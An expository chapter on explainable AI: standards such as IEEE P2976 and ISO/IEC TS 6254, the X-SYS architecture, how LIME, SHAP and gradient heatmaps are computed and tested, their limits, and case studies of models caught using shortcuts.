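In its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing AI risks, NIST lists "valid and reliable" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of trustworthy systems and does not treat explainability as a substitute for performance.

### P2976: requirements for the word "explainable"

IEEE is developing P2976, a standard meant to set requirements for calling a system explainable. Its current title is *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*. As with IEEE 2894, the authorisation date is misleading. IEEE SA listed P2976 among modified projects in November 2025, nearly five years after the project began.

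IEEE authorised work on its *Standard for XAI* (2021) in February 2021. The working group planned to submit a draft for ballot in January 2024 and finish that July, but it missed both dates. In October 2025, an IEEE committee recommended an extension until 31 December 2027 (IEEE, 2025).

The original purpose was to let engineers move AI systems from one implementation to another, which had little to do with trust. IEEE planned an XML schema, a machine-readable template, to describe the requirements. It also noted that many products already claimed to offer XAI, but there was no common method for classifying them. The current scope no longer mentions the schema, and the title no longer includes "interoperability".

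A common definition would help buyers. Currently, a supplier can call the intensive-care model explainable because it comes with a bar chart, and the hospital has no agreed grounds for objecting. But a single label for a system fits badly with ISO/IEC's definition, in which explainability depends on the audience. The model might be fully explainable to its developer but not at all to the patient. A label that doesn't specify the audience could mislead a hospital more than having no label.

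A label could also be correct but irrelevant to safety. The one-line rule that flags anyone over 60 from Hospital B would deserve the highest class under almost any sensible requirement, even though it relies on a shortcut.

### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | What people explain | To whom | How they judge it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 2894 (2024) | Data, models and outputs | Developers, customers, subjects | Fidelity, sensitivity and users' opinions | No, it is a guide |
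| TS 6254 (2025) | Behaviour of models and systems, by rationale or justification | Ten kinds of stakeholder | Separate evaluation of the explanation and of what it adds to evaluating the system | No, it gives guidance |
| NISTIR 8312 (2021), NIST's four principles | Outputs and processes | The intended recipients | Whether they understand it and whether it is accurate; knowledge limits apply to the system | No, it proposes principles |
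| P2976 (in development) | Methods, algorithms, applications and systems | Developers and end users | Requirements for partial and full explainability | It would bind anyone who claims to meet it |

In the software engineering paper *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) find that there is still no universally applicable definition of an explainable system or guide to building one. Most of the research definitions they compare depend on whether an explanation helps somebody understand something. After examining the requirements for such systems, they propose that the definition also require the explanation to be correct. The proposal isn't radical, since NIST made accuracy a principle in 2021, but it would exclude false explanations that everyone finds clear.

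Safety standards for road vehicles start with what a manufacturer has to establish about a vehicle and bring in explanation where it might help. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, 2026) examines four such publications for clauses that call for explanatory evidence, openly or by implication. One of them, ISO/PAS 8800:2024, treats explainability as a safety-related property and lists counterfactual analysis among its techniques. The standards describe required outcomes without prescribing XAI methods, so Priyadershi had to interpret what kind of explanation would satisfy a demand for, say, causal evidence. Those interpretations are open to dispute, but starting from required outcomes forces a manufacturer to say what an explanation is for before choosing one.

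### From explanation methods to explanation systems

*X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that an XAI programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, treated the explainable model and the explanation interface as complementary parts of one process. Either part can fail alone. If the attribution method correctly gives the hospital 25 points, but a designer has set the screen to show only "clinical factors", the doctor sees oxygen and age but not the hospital, and her explanation is false by omission.

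People were building explanation systems before deep learning. Labarta and colleagues trace them back to Full Spectrum Command, a 2002 military simulation that other researchers describe as the first known XAI system. In 2006, Core and colleagues published a modular design that separated reasoning, logging and interaction. More recent work covers parts of the problem. ASCENT provides a standard vocabulary for describing and searching for XAI solutions but doesn't cover how to run them, and Haas and colleagues (2024) offer a development process with one worked example.

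Most developers today attach a toolkit such as Captum or SHAP to a finished model and produce charts from it. Labarta and colleagues think this can be enough for a single inspection, but becomes awkward when many people need explanations every day from a model that keeps changing. X-SYS is their reference architecture for that situation, a reusable blueprint of a system's parts and how they connect. Its five components are interface services, explanation services, model services, data services, and orchestration and governance.

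Suppose the hospital builds its explanation system this way, and a doctor clicks on the 74-year-old's 70% risk to ask for the reasons.

1. The interface service turns her click into a request that identifies the patient, the prediction and the type of explanation.
2. Orchestration and governance checks that her role entitles her to see the record, logs the request and looks for a stored answer. It finds none, so it forwards the request to the explanation service.
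3. The explanation service obtains access to version 3.2 of the network from model services. From data services it obtains the man's record and a reference group of past patients, whose average risk is 20%. Both requests go through governance.
4. It runs the network on many altered versions of his record and calculates 15 points for oxygen, 10 for age and 25 for the hospital.
5. Data services store the scores together with the model version, the data and the settings.
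6. Governance passes the scores to the interface, which draws the bar chart.

If she then asks what the risk would be with a different referring hospital, the request takes the same path, and the network has to run again. Labarta and colleagues call her actions "interaction demand" and the system's capabilities "interaction supply". Each new action a user can take on the screen needs a part of the system that can compute, find or store the answer.

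### Four quality attributes

Labarta and colleagues organise the design around scalability, traceability, adaptability and responsiveness, which they abbreviate to STAR.

Responsiveness means answering before the user loses her train of thought, which they put at about one second. That is hard for some methods. If an attribution needs 2,000 runs of the network at 5 milliseconds each, the doctor waits 10 seconds. The hospital could calculate and store every patient's chart overnight, or use a faster approximation, but both can affect fidelity. If a nurse measures the man's oxygen again in the morning, last night's chart explains an outdated prediction, and the system has to detect the change and discard the chart. An approximation may be faster because it describes the network less exactly.

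Scalability means handling many requests and different kinds of users. Forty doctors may open charts during the morning round while an auditor requests 10,000 more, and the auditor needs a different view from the doctors. Adaptability lets the hospital replace LIME with another method, or add a new model, without rebuilding the screens. But if the method changes between March and April, a doctor who compares charts from those months may be comparing two methods without knowing it.

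Traceability deals with that problem by letting people reconstruct which model, data and configuration produced an explanation, and who asked for it. Labarta and colleagues connect this to the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs.

The evidence that X-SYS delivers these qualities is thin so far. Labarta and colleagues have built one system with it, SemanticLens, which explains models that work with images. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the architecture helps designers or works for other kinds of data, and they propose no systematic way to measure the four attributes under realistic load. Governance in SemanticLens is particularly sparse, consisting of agreed formats for the messages between components. A search request in the code they print contains the search words, an identifier for the network and the name of the model that interprets the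 words, but has no field for the user, the time or the version of the data. A hospital that needed an audit trail would have to record those elsewhere.

### What a traceable explanation can prove

Suppose the hospital has done that, and the 74-year-old's family later complains about his treatment. An investigator finds the log entry, which shows that the chart came from version 3.2 of the network, an oxygen reading of 87%, a particular reference group, and 2,000 runs with a recorded random seed (the number that fixes the method's random choices). She repeats the calculation and gets 15, 10 and 25 again. If nobody has tampered with the log, she has established where the chart came from and what the doctor could have seen, which may settle a dispute about who knew what.

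She has not established that the hospital code contributed 25 points, because a useless method that gave every patient the same three scores would leave an equally tidy record and reproduce its results every time. She also hasn't learned whether the network is any good, because the log would look the same whether or not the network used the shortcut.

A log can discredit an explanation much more easily than it can support one. If it showed that the prediction came from version 3.2 and the chart from version 3.1, the investigator would have good reason to disregard the chart. Traceability also helps investigators check whether other evidence applies to the version in use. A test report on version 3.1 is weak evidence about version 3.2 if the developer retrained the network in between, and without version records nobody would notice the mismatch. Bloomfield and Rushby described the same problem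 with their test oracle, which was validated before the requirements changed.

Explanation software can also let people experiment on the model, beyond keeping records. In SemanticLens, a user can find a component inside the network that seems to respond to something suspicious and change how strongly it responds. The system multiplies the component's activation by 1 + m, where the user chooses m between −1 and 1. At −1 the component is off, and at 1 its activation doubles. Labarta and colleagues tried this on a picture of a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with the word "regular" added. The model misclassified the picture. The component that responded to text in images had the highest attribution, and when they switched it off, the prediction went back to melanoma.

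That result is much better evidence than a log entry, because switching off the component would probably have made no difference if the attribution had been wrong. But it comes from a single picture with words added to it. To find out whether the model is safe to use, a hospital would need to know how many of its own pictures contain rulers, labels or other text, how often the model gets those wrong, and whether switching off the component causes new errors elsewhere.

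## How explanations are computed, and whether they describe the model

A score of 25 points for the referring hospital depends both on the network and on somebody's decision about what its output would be without the hospital code. That decision is needed because a network built for three inputs can't run on two. Explanation methods handle the missing input in different ways, so they can give different scores for the same prediction.

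Suppose a second patient is 80, has low oxygen and comes from Hospital B, and the network puts her risk at 80%. The developer picks a reference patient of ordinary age with normal oxygen, from another hospital, whose risk is 10%. There are eight ways to combine the two patients' values for age, oxygen and hospital, and the developer can run the network on all of them. In the table, A stands for age, O for oxygen and H for hospital.

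| Inputs taken from her record | Network's output |
|---|---|
| None | v(none) = 0.10 |
| Age | v(A) = 0.20 |
| Oxygen | v(O) = 0.30 |
| Hospital | v(H) = 0.30 |
| Age and oxygen | v(AO) = 0.40 |
| Age and hospital | v(AH) = 0.40 |
| Oxygen and hospital | v(OH) = 0.70 |
| All three | v(AOH) = 0.80 |

Her low oxygen and Hospital B each add 20 points to the reference patient's risk on their own, but together they add 60. The extra 20 points are an interaction, an effect that two inputs have only in combination.

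### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain single predictions of any classifier without looking inside it. It works in four steps:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image.
2. Switch off parts at random to make thousands of variants, and run the model on each one.
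3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few of the parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

More formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

Here f is the original model, Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, and L is the error of g near the case in question:

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

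The sum runs over the variants z, D is the distance from the original input x, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood that counts as "near".

Suppose LIME uses each of the eight mixtures once, and σ is set so that each input switched to its reference value divides a mixture's weight by four. The best-fitting linear model then gives age 10 points, oxygen 36 and the hospital 36. If σ is so large that all eight mixtures count equally, the scores are 10, 30 and 30, although the network is the same. With the smaller σ, the fitted model gives the woman a risk of 79%, very close to the network's 80%. It gives the reference patient −3%, but LIME's explanation is only meant to hold near the woman.

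Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They also noted that the chosen parts may be unable to express what the model does. For example, if it labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches will show that the colour was the reason. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the variants and showing that figure to the user. LIME's random sampling also adds error, because two runs can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) concludes that this uncertainty is too important to overlook.

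### Shapley values and SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases its method, SHAP, on a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The inputs are the players, and the payoff is the 70-point difference between the reference patient's risk and the woman's. The developer starts with the reference record, replaces its values with the woman's one at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the output. These changes depend on the order of the replacements, so the developer averages each input's effect over all possible orders.

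| Order | Age adds | Oxygen adds | Hospital adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, O, H | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A, H, O | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| O, A, H | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| O, H, A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| H, A, O | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| H, O, A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| **Average** | **0.10** | **0.30** | **0.30** |

The general formula groups together the orders in which the same inputs come before input i:

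φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, where |S| is the number of inputs in S and n is the total number of inputs. For oxygen, the four sets are the empty set, A, H and AH, so the sum is ⅓ × 0.20 + ⅙ × 0.20 + ⅙ × 0.40 + ⅓ × 0.40 = 0.30.

The number of sets doubles with each extra input and passes a billion at 30, so software usually approximates the sum. Lundberg and Lee showed that replacing LIME's distance weights with a particular formula makes its regression give exactly the Shapley values. They also showed that, among explanations that add up one score per input, only Shapley values have these three properties: the scores and the starting value add up to the prediction; an absent input scores zero; and if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs,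 its score does not fall.

Despite this result, Shapley values can mislead, because a sum of three separate scores cannot show an interaction. SHAP splits the extra 20 points evenly between oxygen and the hospital. A second network with no interaction, which adds 10 points for age, 30 for low oxygen and 30 for Hospital B, would give the woman the same 80% and the same chart. But if she had come from another hospital, the first network's estimate would fall to 40% and the second's to 50%. A doctor who subtracted the hospital's 30 points from 80 would be right about the second network and wrong about the first. Similarly, the 74-year-old's hospital scored 25 points, although a different hospital would have lowered his risk by 22.

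The scores also depend on the baseline, the case or group of cases that supplies the values for absent inputs. Suppose the developer keeps the reference patient's age and oxygen but makes him a patient of Hospital B. The starting risk is now 30%. Age still gets 10 points and oxygen 40, but the hospital gets 0 because its code never changes. These scores are a sensible explanation of why this woman's risk is higher than that of a typical patient from Hospital B, but a reader who concluded from them that the network doesn't use the referring hospital would be badly wrong.

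With a whole group of reference patients, the developer can fill in the absent inputs with values drawn at random from the group, or only with values that tend to occur alongside the inputs she has kept. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two methods agree only if the inputs are independent of one another, which they aren't here because Hospital B sends the sickest patients. Random values produce unrealistic records, such as a Hospital B patient with perfect oxygen, and the network's output for them may mean little. Realistic values can give one input credit for another's effect. Even if the network did not use the hospital code, the code would get some of the credit, because knowing that a patient came from Hospital B makes low oxygen more likely and so raises the patient's expected risk.

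### Heatmaps, counterfactuals and interpretable models

A photograph has far too many pixels for anyone to try every combination, so developers often explain image models with gradients. The gradient ∂S/∂x is the rate at which the output S changes as each pixel of the image x changes slightly. Colouring the pixels by this rate produces a heatmap, or saliency map. Gradients describe only tiny changes, though, and a network that is already almost certain may hardly respond to a tiny change in any pixel. Integrated Gradients therefore averages the gradients along a path from a baseline image x′, often a black one, to the real image:

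(x − x′) × ∫ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero even if the network relies on that dark patch, because the difference between the pixel and the baseline (x − x′) is zero. Another common method, Grad-CAM, uses the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer.

A counterfactual gives the model's output for one altered record, without dividing credit among the inputs. The developer can check the statement "From another hospital, her risk would have been 40%" by running the network once on the altered record. "With normal oxygen, her risk would have been 40%" is just as true. But a screen designer who shows only one of these statements chooses which input the doctor will think about, and neither statement alone reveals how the two inputs interact.

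A doctor could read the interaction directly from an interpretable model. For example, the hospital could use a points system that starts at 10%, then adds 10 points for advanced age, 20 for low oxygen, 20 for Hospital B and a further 20 for low oxygen and Hospital B together. It would give the same eight outputs as the network. Lundberg and Lee wrote that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. They designed SHAP for models too complex to describe that briefly, where an explanation has to leave something out.

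### Randomisation tests

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a real network, so researchers test fidelity indirectly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a trained network's heatmap should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

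Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model. Edges often coincide with the object in a picture, so a viewer can easily mistake an edge map for a good explanation.

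After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, a bird was still recognisable in the Integrated Gradients heatmaps, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. They explained that methods of this kind roughly multiply the gradient by the image, so the image remains visible even when the gradient is noise. They concluded that people can't judge a heatmap's fidelity to the model by looking at it.

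Passing the test shows much less about an explanation method than failing it does. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A program that computed arbitrary numbers from the network's weights would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did.

Later work has made failures harder to interpret as well. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed on specially designed tasks where each picture contained several objects but only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation may have failed earlier partly because the pictures contained one prominent object, which any network, trained or not, would tend to pick out.

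*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, classes the randomisation test as a measure of fidelity and notes that it works for any type of explanation whose similarity can be measured. The result can depend on which similarity measure is used. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image model with a built-in heatmap. After full randomisation, the old and new heatmaps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical in proportion, which suggests that the method failed the test. But the most important tenth of patches in each heatmap had an overlap of only 0.109, about what chance would produce, so the method passed by that measure. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) measures change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a heatmap would count as unchanged even if every score switched sign.

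The test can also be hard to interpret when only some layers change. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's heatmaps stayed almost identical (rank correlation of about 1.00) after the researchers randomised a network's last three layers. The paper explains that the method's scores are largely unaffected by the weights of the final layers, and treats the test as one diagnostic tool among others.

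### When methods disagree

Most people who use these methods never run such tests and instead check whether several methods give matching results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

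Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures and applied them to six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. One dataset described criminal defendants by seven features. Any two lists of five out of seven features must share at least three, so the fairly high overlap between the methods' lists of the five most important features was weak evidence of agreement. The order of the features was a better test, and for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

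For images, how closely the explanation methods agreed depended on whether they scored patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, both applied to patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), both of which scored single pixels.

The researchers then showed people pairs of conflicting explanations for a prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. When they chose one, it was often SHAP.

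Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. The woman's hospital scored 30 points against one reference patient and 0 against another, and both scores were correct. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes little sense to ask which explanation is correct, because the methods calculate different quantities. They propose that anyone who publishes attributions should report the assumptions behind them, including the baseline and the treatment of absent inputs. *GRANITE* (2026) also traces disagreement to how methods fill in absent inputs and handle interactions, then looks for regions of the data where these choices make no difference. In such a region, a hospital could rely on the chart without first settling which method to use.

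Researchers also disagree about how to test an explanation's fidelity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that each test defines a different quantity, because the form of an explanation does not determine what it claims. On the woman's chart, "Oxygen: 30 points" could mean that oxygen adds 30 points on average over all the orders, which is true. It could also mean that her risk would fall by 30 points if her oxygen were normal, which is false, since it would fall by 40. Which claim to test depends only on how someone uses the chart. A doctor deciding what to do is far more likely to have the second one in mind.

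If each method is right about its own quantity, as this defence holds, a hospital cannot just ask whether a chart has high fidelity. It must specify what it wants to know about the model and then check whether the chart shows it.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Users often want to know how a model behaves near a particular case, such as whether its output rises, falls or stays the same as an input increases. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

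The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the model belongs to a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a function made of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

Suppose a user tries to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart from the scores alone. Sensitivity is the probability that her test detects a behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the probability that it correctly reports its absence, both taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

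specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each, so no test based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with a single input, where the SHAP score is the prediction minus the average prediction. If a network that uses only oxygen level predicts a 40% risk for a patient at 87%, and its average prediction over the reference group is 10%, oxygen scores 30 points. In one version of this network, the risk is flat around 87%, while in another it climbs steeply as oxygen drops below that level. Adjusting the outputs for patients far from 87% could give both versions the same average, and therefore the same score. Because the score depends partly on those distant outputs, it doesn't determine how the network behaves near 87%. A positive score therefore does not show that raising the input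 would raise the output, and a score of zero does not show that the model ignores the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether a guarantee that fails for the worst model still holds for most models that people train. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each, and compared the conclusions a user would draw from the scores with what the networks did when the inputs changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but nobody could have known in advance which method would work on which dataset. On images, every method performed about as badly as chance.

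The theorem does not show that attributions are useless, or that nobody can find out how a network behaves. SHAP describes linear models correctly, and plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes. A user can also run the model on many altered inputs and look at what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for how often this would detect that a model is sensitive to an input:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

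In this formula, n is the number of runs, ε is the smallest effect that matters, δ is the range of the input searched, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%, and the method never raises a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs that might act together. For ten pixels of a watermark, a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

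The intensive-care model's hospital code takes only a few values, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The developer's task is also much easier than in the general case, because she can change the code in every patient's record, run the network again and count how many risk scores change.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, on global rankings of correlated inputs. No such ranking can be at once faithful to each trained model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it orders every input without ties. When two inputs carry much the same information, some equally good models will rely more on one and some more on the other. A faithful ranking has to change from model to model, so it isn't stable. In a survey of 77 public datasets, the researchers found unstable rankings in 68%.

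For the intensive-care model, the correlated inputs would be low oxygen and Hospital B. Hospital B might rank first after one training run and low oxygen after the next, and each ranking could be accurate for the network it describes. A chart of version 3.1 may therefore be a poor guide to version 3.2, even if the data and design are the same. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the difference is too small to trust. The average is a stable measure of what the data support. But the hospital using the model runs only one network, and the average might hide that network's heavy reliance on the shortcut.

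### Scores for fidelity and robustness

Elia and colleagues propose a score to help developers decide whether a chart is good enough. The score multiplies fidelity by robustness. Fidelity is either 0 or 1, depending on the two randomisation tests, so even a very stable explanation gets zero if it would look the same for a random model.

Multiplying fidelity by robustness is sensible, but any explanation that passes the randomisation tests gets a fidelity score of 1. Those tests can only show that an explanation depends on the model in some way, so one that depends on it in the wrong way also gets 1, and its final score is then just its robustness score.

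The robustness figure can also overstate how robust the explanations are. Elia and colleagues use normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives most weight to the top places, to compare the importance rankings from the retrained models. In its usual form, NDCG divides each input's importance by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides by the total for the correct order. The 74-year-old's chart gives 25 points to the hospital, 15 to oxygen and 10 to age. If retraining moves oxygen above the hospital, the similarity is still 0.91. If it reverses the order completely, the similarity is 0.81, which still passes the 0.8 threshold for a good score because there are only three inputs. Longer lists can produce lower values, so a developer with a short list should first work out what the worst possible ranking would score.

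Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two criteria instead of a score. Explanation method robustness applies to a single method. It should give similar explanations for similar models or cases, and distinct explanations for distinct ones. In their notation, the requirement for similar cases is

d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) < ε ⇒ d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) < δ,

where zᵢ and zⱼ are two cases with their predictions, X gives the explanation, d′ and d measure distance, and ε and δ are tolerances that depend on the context. Explanatory robustness applies to several methods with the same goal. They should give the same explanation of one prediction and different explanations of different ones. A developer would check each method separately before comparing them.

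Requiring different explanations for different cases rules out methods that give the same explanation regardless of the case. Schuster and Boge count the heatmaps that persisted after randomisation as a failure of this kind, but they allow exceptions to the requirement, since two different patients may have high scores for the same reason. They also cite a study in which adding a constant to every input changed several types of heatmap although the network's predictions stayed identical. This violates the requirement that similar cases get similar explanations.

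Popular methods often fail Schuster and Boge's criteria, and a failure is a good reason for distrust. But their proposal is purely conceptual, and they leave it to future experiments to show how closely meeting the criteria correlates with being correct.

### Whether agreement shows accuracy

Agreement between methods is weak evidence if they are likely to make the same mistakes, and LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, SHAP and several other methods produce explanations of the same additive form, and that SHAP is LIME's regression with different weights. With the wide neighbourhood, LIME gives the woman's inputs 10, 30 and 30 points, the same as SHAP. Both miss the interaction and would lead a doctor to underestimate how much the referring hospital matters.

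In experiments by Krishna and colleagues, explanation methods agreed when they made similar calculations. On the data about defendants, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients. Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, which it resembles mathematically. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The similar methods would have agreed whether or not their calculations described the network well.

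Agreement between explanation methods is not independent confirmation that the explanations are right if the model was trained to produce that agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement part of the training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. A model trained this way may still be easier to explain. Earlier work cited by Krishna and colleagues shows that a provider with a stake in the outcome can also deliberately distort explanations to make them look harmless.

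A better check uses a method that doesn't split the prediction into a sum of feature contributions. The developer could run the network on the same record with another hospital's code and compare the change in risk with the 30 points that the SHAP chart gives the hospital. The risk falls by 40 points. She can infer from the mismatch that the hospital's effect depends on something else in the record, and she could find out what by running the network again with normal oxygen.

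## Whether explanations expose faults

A developer who suspects that the network relies on the hospital code can test this by changing the code and rerunning the network. Explanations would be more useful if they also revealed faults that nobody had thought to test for. Their advocates can point to well-known cases of models that gave right answers for the wrong reasons. In some of these, the explanation came before any sign of trouble, while in others people already had such signs and used the explanation to decide where to look.

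### Faults that explanations brought to light

The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a lower risk of death comes from a mid-1990s project. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset the network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler model built on a weighted sum of the inputs. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, and one of those rules was that asthma lowered the risk of death.

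Nobody had found the pattern in the network itself, but the researchers reasoned that if the rules contained it, the network must have learned it too. They knew how to fix the asthma problem, for instance by removing that input, but they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. It might have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they also received aggressive treatment. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but let them correct it by changing one weight.

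Caruana and colleagues later trained a new kind of interpretable model on 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up one curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs, so a reader can inspect every part as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also revealed a new pattern, with lower predicted risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Recognizing this as a possible fault took medical knowledge as well as the graphs. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but left the question for further investigation.

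A post hoc explanation gave the first clue that an image classifier was using copyright tags to recognise horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precision of 80.45% for an older type of classifier and 81.60% for a neural network. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

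The researchers confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag by editing the pictures. When they cut out the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, it classified the car as a horse.

The neural network had its own shortcut. It needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the extra space by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 types of object. They found it with SpRAy, a program that groups similar heatmaps so that a person can review each group, and they confirmed it by changing the padding. The network's heatmaps for horses had looked convincing, but they did not show how it recognised aeroplanes.

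### Suspicions that explanations sharpened

To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. Then they showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

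That is a large change, but the two mistakes, a husky on snow and a wolf without it, had already led 12 students to suspect that the classifier relied on snow. The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. It also didn't include a good classifier, so it can't show how often explanations lead people to distrust one.

Another of their experiments makes a stronger case for explanations because it included a better model. The task was to tell Christian from atheist posts in online newsgroups. One classifier relied partly on irrelevant words from the message headers, such as "Posting". It scored 94.0% on held-out posts, against 88.6% for a version trained on cleaned data. On websites about the same subjects, it scored 57.3% and the version trained on cleaned data scored 69.0%. Online workers who compared explanations of both classifiers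 were good at picking the one that did better on the websites, even though it had scored lower on the held-out posts.

In a well-known case from the COVID-19 pandemic, testing revealed a fault before any explanation did. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays, using the same kind of data as other researchers. The positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones from a single US hospital. On X-rays from other hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Heatmaps then suggested some reasons, including the printed markers that label the left or right side of the body and the position of the patient's shoulders.

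DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the odds in the negative image more than the markers had, and none lowered them more in the positive one.

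DeGrave and colleagues conclude from this work that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their best argument is that testing a model at other hospitals won't reveal a shortcut that also works there. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at new hospitals, so if more men than women had the disease at both the original and new hospitals, a model could use sex as a shortcut at both.

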